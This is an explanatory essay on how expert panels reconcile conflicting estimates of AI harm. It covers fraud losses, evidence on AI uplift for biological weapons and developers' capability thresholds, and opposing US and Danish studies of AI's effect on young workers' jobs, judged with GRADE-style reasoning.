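# How expert bodies reconcile divergent estimates of AI-caused harm

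## What an estimate of AI harm measures, and why two estimates differ

Online crime involving artificial intelligence cost victims $893 million in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The consultancy Deloitte forecast in 2024 that generative AI, which produces text, images and speech, could push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027.

Deloitte's figure is about 45 times the FBI's. Gaps of this size are common in work on AI harm, and a group of experts often has to decide what a minister or regulator should make of them. In a multi-agency body, several official organisations, such as UN agencies, produce one assessment together. A national panel is a group of experts appointed by one country's government or academy of sciences to answer a question. An independent research group has no official mandate and picks its own questions. Such bodies have argued over climate,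 pesticides, radiation and war deaths for decades, but AI is new to them.

### The target quantity

Every estimate has a target quantity, defined by which harm it measures, to whom, where, over what period, and compared with what. Medical reviewers define theirs by framing each question in terms of its population, intervention, comparison and outcome, a structure that Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in the *BMJ*. Framing the two fraud figures the same way removes most of the conflict between them.

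| | FBI, $893 million | Deloitte, $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Apparently all fraud losses, with or without AI |
| To whom | People and firms that complained to the FBI | Banks and their customers |
| Where | Chiefly the United States | United States |
| Period | 2025 | 2027 |
| Compared with what | Nothing | 2023, when losses were $12.3 billion |

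Deloitte's $40 billion forecast seems to cover fraud of every kind, not only fraud that uses AI. Deloitte's analysts started from the 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks, scored each for its exposure to generative AI, and gave each a growth rate. Their starting total of $12.3 billion is therefore more comparable to the FBI's total for all online crime, which was $20.9 billion in 2025 according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). At Deloitte's stated growth rate of 32% a year, losses would have reached about $21.4 billion by 2025, halfway through the forecast period, which is within 3% of the FBI's total.

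That agreement does not show that AI caused the growth. Showing that requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the AI system or another suspected cause. The harm AI did is the harm that occurred minus the harm that would have occurred anyway, and the second amount cannot be observed. By the FBI's figures, losses to fake technical support rose from $925 million in 2023 to $2.1 billion in 2025, yet complaints mentioning AI made up only $19 million of the 2025 total. The scammers may have used AI without the victims noticing, or they may just have made more phone calls. Deloitte's forecast does not provide a counterfactual, because its conservative, base and aggressive scenarios all assume some use of generative AI.

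Attribution is the judgment that a given thing caused a given harm, or a share of a total. The FBI leaves much of that judgment to the victims, since its AI total consists of complaints that contain AI-related information. Investment scams with a reported AI link cost $632 million in 2025, while all investment scams cost over $8 billion. The FBI took the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true of some victims, but the gap would look the same if most investment scammers used no AI.

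SecureWorld called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". If the victims who mentioned AI were right, the figure is a minimum for losses in which AI played some part. The losses that AI caused could be lower, because some of these people would have paid a scammer who had no AI. As the FBI pointed out, people have manipulated video and audio for decades.

### Harm so far and harm to come

The FBI's total counts harm that people have already suffered, so an auditor could check the 22,364 complaints behind it and correct it. Much of the argument over AI is about the probability of future harm. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people averages out at 10,000 deaths, but nobody can count those deaths, and there is a 99% chance that the disaster will not happen. A single outcome cannot show whether 1% was the right estimate.

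*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a hazard as a source of risk, a harm as an adverse outcome that has occurred, and risk as the combination of an event's likelihood and the severity of its outcome. Touzet and colleagues treat developers' tests of what a model can do, in areas such as hacking or biology, as only one input to a risk estimate, and they object to the common shortcut of taking a high score as a measure of danger. A risk estimate must also account for the people who would misuse the model, their targets, and each step between the misuse and the damage.

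The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, also separates AI risks that have already produced documented harms from those that remain uncertain but could be severe. Policymakers therefore face what it calls an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Even for AI scams, which are well documented, Bengio, Clare and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or serious the harm is.

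### Why estimates diverge

Five things drive estimates apart, and a single pair of numbers can suffer from several at once.

1. Different target quantities. The $893 million covers complaints that mention AI, and the $40 billion seems to cover all fraud.
2. Different data. US employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts that they announced between January and November 2026, while several studies have found no mass unemployment from AI, as the Chinese financial site CFi.CN reported in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).
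3. Different models or assumptions. Deloitte's conservative scenario for 2027 comes to about $22 billion, according to the trade site Biometric Update, little more than half of the $40 billion.
4. Different judgments by experts. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that AI progress to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, and two forecasters who lean different ways will draw different odds of disaster from the same facts.
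5. Different interests. Deloitte sells advice to banks, and its forecast ends with a call for banks to step up their investment in fraud teams.

The job-cut figures come from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tallies employers' announcements and the reasons they give. Cuts that employers attributed to AI rose more than sixteenfold between October and November 2026, CFi.CN reported. All announced cuts rose by 71% over the same period, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The technology did not change sixteenfold in those weeks. The series tracks employers' explanations, and an employer may well prefer to tell investors about automation than about weak sales.

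An interest in the result can have a large effect on a whole literature, though it does not by itself make a number wrong. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive. Someone reading only the journals would have counted 48 successes and three failures, when the true split was close to even.

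### Grading the evidence

Evidence grading means rating a body of evidence by fixed rules, according to how far one can trust it. Medicine has a widely used system for this, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which a working group of health researchers began to develop in 2000. Reviewers take one outcome at a time and rate all the studies of it together. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE Handbook*, define the four possible ratings by how far the truth may lie from the estimate:

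- High: the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.
- Moderate: the true effect is probably close, but may be substantially different.
- Low: the true effect may be substantially different.
- Very low: the true effect is likely to be substantially different.

Randomised trials, which assign treatment by chance, start with a rating of high. Observational studies, which compare people who did and did not get the treatment outside an experiment, start at low because the two groups may differ in ways that nobody measured.

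Reviewers can then lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five reasons. Risk of bias means flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies. Inconsistency means results that differ for no reason anyone can find. Evidence is indirect when the people, treatments or outcomes in the studies are not the ones the question is about, and imprecise when the margin of error is too wide. The fifth reason is publication bias, which occurs when unwelcome results go unpublished, as with the antidepressants.

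Three reasons can justify raising a rating, and they matter mostly for observational studies. The first is a large effect. Babies who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who slept on their backs, and Guyatt and colleagues consider that enough to raise the rating by one level. The second is a dose-response gradient, where more of the cause goes with more of the effect. A gradient can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but heavy smokers drank the most coffee, and smoking was the cause. The third is that the effect appears even though any remaining bias would have hidden it. Guyatt and colleagues leave this reason out of their simplified version of the system.

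In an invented AI study, a bank that also sells voice-detection software surveys 1,000 customers over 65 who reported a scam call. Of the 400 who believe the caller used an AI clone of a relative's voice, 48 (12%) lost money. Of the other 600, 30 (5%) did. The risk of losing money is 2.4 times as high in the first group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 3.7.

The study is observational, so its rating starts at low. People who lost money have a strong motive to decide afterwards that the voice was fake, which blurs the line between the two groups, and this risk of bias lowers the rating to very low. That is the lowest rating, but reviewers would have other concerns. If the question is about all adults, a study of one bank's older customers is indirect evidence. Reviewers might also suspect publication bias, because the only study is fairly small and comes from a company that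 sells the remedy. Inconsistency does not apply to a single study, and the interval is wide but entirely above 1.

Guyatt and colleagues would consider raising the rating by one level for a relative risk above 2, but only if bias has not already lowered the rating and the interval excludes smaller values. This study fails both conditions, so its rating stays at very low. This means that the true figure is probably well above or well below 2.4, not that voice cloning is harmless.

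The bank could improve the design by randomly assigning volunteers to get a simulated scam call in either a cloned voice or a stranger's. That evidence would start with a grade of high and perhaps drop one level for indirectness, since volunteers who expect a test differ from ordinary victims.

Two careful reviewers using GRADE can still disagree. Schünemann and colleagues describe a body of evidence with mild doubts under three headings, for which one reviewer keeps the rating at high and another lowers it to moderate. They claim only that GRADE requires reviewers to make their judgments openly, not that it makes those judgments reproducible. They also reject expert opinion as a category of evidence, because an opinion is an interpretation of evidence. This is sensible for drugs, but it makes GRADE of little use for events that have never happened, where most of what is available is opinion.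 Other fields have their own scales, such as the confidence terms of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

### What a panel can do with a disagreement

A panel faced with two clashing numbers can explain the disagreement, narrow it, or report it.

Reviewers can sometimes explain why estimates differ by splitting the people studied into groups. Trials of carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a narrowed artery in the neck, gave very different results. When reviewers split the patients up, they found that the operation helped people with symptoms and severe narrowing but not people with moderate narrowing and no symptoms. Under GRADE, Schünemann and colleagues write, reviewers who find such an explanation should publish separate estimates without changing their rating of the evidence. Reviewers could treat the opposite findings of American and Danish studies of AI's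 effect on young workers' jobs the same way. But such explanations are easy to invent after the fact, and most apparent differences between subgroups turn out to be spurious. A panel should therefore put more trust in an explanation that someone proposed before seeing the results.

Narrowing means bringing estimates closer together. New data can do this, and so can a meeting at which experts compare their reasons. Source weighting, which means deciding which studies, data or experts count and how much, often does it too. For example, nine trials tested whether steroids shorten hospital stays for pneumonia. Stays were one day shorter with steroids in the three sound trials, which had 1,288 patients, and 4.4 days shorter in the six weaker ones, which had 359. The reviewers used the three sound trials, a decision that Guyatt and colleagues endorse. Panels can also pool, which means combining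 several experts' numbers by a formula such as a mean or a median. But a formula can be applied to any numbers, even when the result doesn't estimate anything. One such result is $20.4 billion, the mean of $893 million and $40 billion.

Reporting means publishing the rival figures with the reasons for them and any evidence that might settle the matter. It suits disagreements that remain after the other two treatments, and business email fraud, in which scammers pose as a company's boss or supplier, may be one. In its aggressive scenario, Deloitte estimated that losses to AI-enabled email fraud would reach about $11.5 billion by 2027. The FBI counted $30 million in complaints involving AI in 2025. Both figures cover email fraud involving AI, so differences in what they measure no longer explain much of the gap. According to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, all such fraud, with or without AI,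 cost $3 billion in 2025, up from $2.7 billion in 2022. If the $11.5 billion is a yearly figure, losses would have to almost quadruple in two years to reach it. A panel could fairly report that the aggressive scenario now looks too high, but it would have to report that nobody knows how much of the $3 billion scammers would have taken without AI.

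## How the International AI Safety Report weighs evidence on biological weapons

Unlike estimates of fraud, which can draw on counts of victims' complaints, estimates of how far AI helps people make biological weapons have to rely on tests, trials and forecasts. These seem to support different conclusions. An international group of experts weighed this evidence in the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026.

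### Who writes the report and who answers for it

World leaders mandated the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 to inform decisions about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, provide its secretariat.

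A team of over 30 people writes the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel's members. The report's list of these countries includes China and India but not the United States.

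The panel gives only technical feedback. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers consider the reviewers' comments, adopt them "where appropriate", and have full discretion over the content, so they can publish a sentence that a panellist objects to. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report, although it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any contributor or any government.

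This must make it easier to publish on a subject where consensus would be hard to reach. The drawback is that the writers settle disagreements while drafting, and readers learn why they preferred one study to another only where they choose to explain it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers, and much of the evidence on biology comes from those companies. The report marks references to companies' own documents with an asterisk, so readers can at least see where a developer is the source.

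### The evidence dilemma in biology

The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The first edition, published in January 2025, also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope because the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest, and because other bodies, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, can cover the broader effects. For several of the emerging risks, the evidence is mostly laboratory studies, modelling and theory. The report uses evidence published before December 2025.

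The risk from biological weapons is hard to assess because the most informative experiment may be illegal. Researchers who tested whether AI helps people make a real weapon could violate national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and publishing the results could help an attacker. They therefore use harmless stand-in tasks. Governments often classify relevant data, and some test results stay secret. Under GRADE, a system for grading medical evidence, nearly all the public evidence counts as indirect, however well the studies were done.

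### What models know, and what developers could not rule out

The most alarming results come from knowledge tests. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. On several other tests of knowledge relevant to weapons, the best models now approach or exceed experts' scores.

The developers' own tests led to a more guarded conclusion. In 2025 three companies released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse:

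- Anthropic found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached its danger threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would find it.
- OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" as a precaution, also without definitive evidence.
- Google DeepMind applied more safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert in its tests.

When a company says it "could not rule out" that a model helps novices make biological weapons, it is describing the limits of its tests and its decision to act as if the model does help. A company with poor tests cannot rule out anything, so the phrase could apply to a model that helps novices a great deal or to one that doesn't help them at all. Bengio and colleagues report the phrase accurately, but they use it or a close variant in the list of key developments, the executive summary, the introduction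 and the biology section. With that much repetition, readers may well take it for a finding that the models are dangerous.

### What experts forecast in 2025

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgments, with their uncertainty, from experts. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) used it to estimate the risk in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

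In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. According to the institute, o3 had already done it by April 2025.

The experts also thought that safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get round safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

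The biology section of the Safety Report gives no probability of this kind, although its writers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities. Omitting the number avoids giving a guess false precision, but a minister who reads of "substantial uncertainty" about the risk cannot tell whether the experts put it between 0.1% and 1% or between 1% and 50%.

### How the writers balance the evidence

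An uplift study measures how much more people can do with an AI system than with the other tools available, usually the internet. Unlike knowledge tests, it includes a group without AI, which shows what people could have done anyway.

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence of real-world uplift as "mixed". Anthropic found that models without safeguards gave people substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon. Earlier studies found little or no effect, and most of their results were not statistically significant. Bengio and colleagues discount these studies because the participants may have been unrepresentative, the samples were small, and AI has improved since.

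Those are fair reasons. GRADE reviewers would call the small samples imprecision and the other two problems indirectness. But the section does not give the size of Anthropic's sample, so readers cannot check whether the same objections apply to the favoured study. It is also unclear which result would benefit Anthropic, since a finding of danger obliges a developer to add safeguards but also helps it advertise its model's capabilities.

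The International AI Safety Report appears to give newer studies more weight than older ones, and evidence about what people manage to do more weight than test scores, though it never states this ranking. After reporting that models match experts on knowledge tests, it immediately adds that the effect on risk in practice remains very uncertain. Elsewhere it describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

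The International AI Safety Report presents disagreement mostly through the phrase "some experts argue." Some argue that novices still face serious barriers in obtaining equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures. Others argue that AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. The report also describes an "ongoing debate" about whether AI mainly enables novices or makes skilled people more efficient. It does not indicate how many experts hold each view or which view is more convincing.

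Neither the report's introduction nor its biology section defines a confidence scale. The report uses "likely", "probably" and "substantial uncertainty" in their everyday senses, whereas the IPCC gives such words fixed meanings. Under one heading, the report calls the evidence of uplift "mixed". A little further on, it says that controlled studies and new tests suggest AI can help substantially more than the internet alone, though larger studies need to confirm this. Both statements are defensible, but they leave different impressions. With a defined scale, the report would have had to give a single rating.

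### The trial that arrived after the deadline

Bengio and colleagues mention another uplift study, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, whose results had not yet been reported. This was very probably the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published on 18 February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, since the Forum was one of its funders. It is the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with hands-on biology work.

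The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI. After four hours of training in using AI, all the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

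The AI group could use any model from three developers. At the start, these were OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 family; Google's Gemini 2.5; and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the last weeks. The developers' safety filters were off, so refusals should not explain a poor result.

Participants had five tasks that together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The researchers told participants the goals but not the methods, and let them try as often as they liked. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

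Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded about four-fifths as often (risk ratio 0.79), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, and the trial's nine successes were too few to detect a difference reliably. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

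Other results favored the AI group. In that group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but dropping people after random assignment can bias a comparison. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

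Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it. The 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) ran from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that the uplift is modest and probably no more than 2.6 times. The 1.42 estimate and its interval are the most informative result in the paper, but they deserve less trust than the main result because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

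Participants' activity records help explain the failures. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices were poorly equipped to notice these errors. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Under GRADE, this trial's evidence would start at high. Reviewers would lower it one level for imprecision and another for indirectness, because the participants were students doing harmless tasks with free materials, not attackers building a weapon. The rating would then be low, or very low if reviewers thought nine successes were few enough to lower it two levels for imprecision.

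### What the forecasters got wrong

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, who predicted the results before they came out. The group included 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
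|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew most about the work, did worst. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the result is a weak reason to ignore virologists. But it does suggest that a panel should not give a forecast extra weight just because a specialist made it.

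Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their answers also moved much closer together, though some of that may be conformity.

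The starting figure of 0.3% is surprisingly low given the 2025 survey, in which experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test. AI had since done so, yet the new median was no higher than the old baseline. The two surveys had different samples and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, which may explain part of the discrepancy. People may also overestimate how much an imagined breakthrough would change their views. If so, panels should be careful with conditional forecasts, including the forecasters' estimate that a repeat of the trial showing a fivefold uplift would raise the risk to 0.7%.

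### Whether the results conflict

The sharpest contrast is with *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), a study done entirely on computers. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval in the laboratory trial ends at 2.62, so the two do not overlap.

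Both studies compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, but Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers, while Hong and colleagues measured living cells and working DNA. These outcomes can differ because someone can get the right procedure from a chatbot and still contaminate the cells.

Some of the help a model could give is lost before lab work begins. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often outperformed novices who were using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide. The troubleshooting test measures only how well a model answers questions written by experts. The forecasts concern epidemics, which would also require someone who wants to cause one. The estimates are of four different quantities, so they can all be right.

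The age of the models explains less than one might expect, because o3, which outperformed 94% of experts on the troubleshooting questions, was available to the AI group throughout the laboratory trial. Age matters more when applying the results today. Hong and colleagues warn that their trial does not estimate the worst case, and they note that newer biology systems make fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the places where participants got stuck.

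The trial also does not contradict the developers. An interval from 0.24 to 2.62 supports both "no significant difference" and "could not rule out", although the first sounds reassuring and the second alarming. A panel could report both by saying that mid-2025 models greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions, and that nobody has shown they improved novices' chances of completing the laboratory work, though an improvement of up to about two and a half times remains possible.

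The remaining disagreement is about which people matter. The trial estimates the effect on an average novice, but an attack might need only one unusually able person, and five people completed the core tasks without AI. The trial also did not include trained biologists, so the undergraduates' struggles give little reason to abandon the view that AI is most dangerous when skilled people use it.

### What Anthropic concluded in autumn 2026

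Anthropic's recent assessments concentrate on skilled users. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of that kind.

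In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. It treated the model as having passed, as it had with earlier models, and kept the corresponding safeguards. The company also says it may spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards for that threshold are in place. This is reasonable for a company deciding what to release, but it is unhelpful to a panel estimating uplift, because the developer has less reason to run the trials that would quantify it.

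Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only experts would catch. In June it had called the same decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. Part of the evidence came from a panel of specialists who rated the model's help from 0 to 4. Two of the chemists gave it the score for help equivalent to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

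Another part was an exercise in which five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Seven of the nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so this rating was an opinion that the exercise did not test. The forecasts for the laboratory trial show how wrong such opinions can be. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the decision, also pointed out that it depended on tests that people have to run.

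Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, reached the same two conclusions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the next models, which followed on 9 November, as one underlying model, with strong biology safeguards on Fable, the version open to everyone. Anthropic again decided the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold.

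The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one exercise, graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision, but doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in advance and asks what higher number would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise.

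## How the UN's AI panel explains opposite findings on young workers' jobs

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the newer Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel reports to the United Nations on all of AI's non-military effects, a wider remit than the Safety Report's.

The panel considered two well-known studies of AI and employment that seemed to conflict. One found that employment had weakened among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI. The other found that AI had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. The panel took the contrast as evidence that institutions shape how AI affects jobs.

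### The panel and its rules

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, established the panel with 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Their annual report must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it.

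The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, describes the panel's mandate as "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements", although the resolution does not mention disagreement among scientists. The text represents a "broad consensus" of the panel's 40 members, which gives them more say than the advisers to the AI Safety Report have. But no member has to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell how many supported a given sentence.

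The preliminary report does not grade its findings by confidence or likelihood, so readers have to judge for themselves whether a randomised trial of AI tutoring in Türkiye deserves more trust than a model of a fully automated economy. The closest it comes to grading them is a list of areas, including labour-market effects, in which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". The United Nations (2026) has announced a first comprehensive report for 2027, which would be a good place to introduce a scale.

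### The American and Danish studies

The panel cites a relative decline of roughly 15% in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing effects near zero. It calls this contrast evidence that "the same technology can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments". It does not say which institutions it means.

The American figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. An occupation counts as exposed if AI could do or speed up much of its work, as with software development. The first version of the paper, from August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations since generative AI came into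 wide use. Employment had not fallen among older workers in the same occupations or among workers in less exposed fields.

The 13% decline is relative to a comparison group, so if employment in that group grew by 5%, the actual fall would be about 9%. The estimate also accounts for shocks to individual firms, so an employer that cut staff of every kind in a bad year should not affect it. A later version of the study reported a 16% decline, which is probably why the panel wrote "roughly 15%". Neither the panel nor the study's abstract gives an interval.

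The gap has since grown. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) put it at 19% but found no widespread loss of jobs to AI.

The Danish researchers started from people's actual use of AI. For Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the main sources were two surveys, in late 2023 and 2024, of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change over time among those who adopted chatbots and subtracts the change among those who did not:

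effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Keen chatbot users may differ from other workers in ways that also affect their pay. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also used employers' policies, since some encouraged chatbots and others did not. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and their confidence intervals ruled out effects larger than 1%. Workers saved about 3% of their time on average, and little of that gain reached their wages.

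Humlum and Vestergaard revised their paper in March 2026 and retitled it *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. The results are still null but slightly less precise, ruling out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. They also hold for early-career jobs. Work did change, however. Employers created new tasks, such as overseeing AI, and some adopters moved into better-paid occupations, though too few to raise average earnings. Humlum has warned that anyone who looks only at headline figures for jobs and wages will miss these changes.

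| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Payroll records of millions of workers | Surveys of 25,000 workers, linked to official records |
| Main group | Ages 22 to 25 | Workers in 11 exposed occupations |
| Measure of AI | How exposed the occupation is | Whether workers and workplaces adopted chatbots |
| Compared with | Less exposed occupations and older workers | Workers and workplaces that did not adopt them |
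| Outcome | Number of people employed | Earnings and hours |
| Period | From late 2022, with data to September 2025 by January 2026 | Two years from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 |
| Result | Relative decline of 13%, later 19% | No effect, with more than 2% ruled out |

### Whether institutions explain the gap

The studies in this table differ in more than country. With only two studies, every difference between them fits the results equally well. The panel chose country after seeing the results, and GRADE reviewers distrust explanations chosen that way.

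The difference in comparison groups could fully explain the opposite findings. Suppose employers cut back equally on hiring junior programmers, whether or not they had adopted AI. The American method would detect the decline because it compares programmers with people in less exposed jobs, but the Danish method would miss it because it compares employers that adopted AI with those that did not.

The American method has the opposite weakness, because it can attribute to AI the effects of anything else that hurts exposed occupations. Interest rates rose in 2022, and technology firms ended a long hiring boom at about the same time. Controlling for shocks to each firm does not remove the effect of a shock that hits programmers harder than other staff in every firm.

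The studies also measure different outcomes. A study of employed people's pay could miss a drop in hiring of young people, because those who never get hired have no pay to measure. Humlum and Vestergaard partly deal with this by measuring hours across whole workplaces, which would fall if hiring did. But total hours would hold steady if employers replaced junior hires with experienced ones, as the American results suggest some did.

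The estimates also cover different periods. The American estimate rose from 13% to 19% in a year, while the Danish estimates stop about two years after ChatGPT appeared. An effect could have emerged in Denmark since then.

The best test is to use one method in both countries, and the Danish researchers have done half of it. According to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Humlum and Vestergaard looked for the American pattern in Danish data and found similar declines among early-career workers. The declines were not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted generative AI. Putting the results together by method gives a different picture from the panel's:

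| | Exposed against less exposed occupations | Adopters against non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Decline among young workers | The panel cites no study |
| Denmark | Similar decline | Effect near zero |

The panel compared the top left cell of this table with the bottom right. There would be evidence that institutions matter if the countries' results differed within a column, but in the only column with two results, they look similar. Denmark was also an unlikely place to find much protection, since its employers can dismiss staff fairly easily by European standards.

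Institutions may still matter. "Similar" declines may differ in size, and somebody may yet apply the Danish method to American data and find large effects. AI may also still be a cause. Firms that had not yet adopted AI may have stopped hiring juniors because they expected it to replace them, or may have lost business to competitors that had adopted it. Karger and colleagues mention other possibilities, including changes in demand and in the supply of workers.

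The panel could have known about the Danish declines. It cites the 2025 version of the Danish paper, although the revision appeared more than three months before the panel's report. It also cites Karger and colleagues for their growth forecasts, and their introduction describes the declines.

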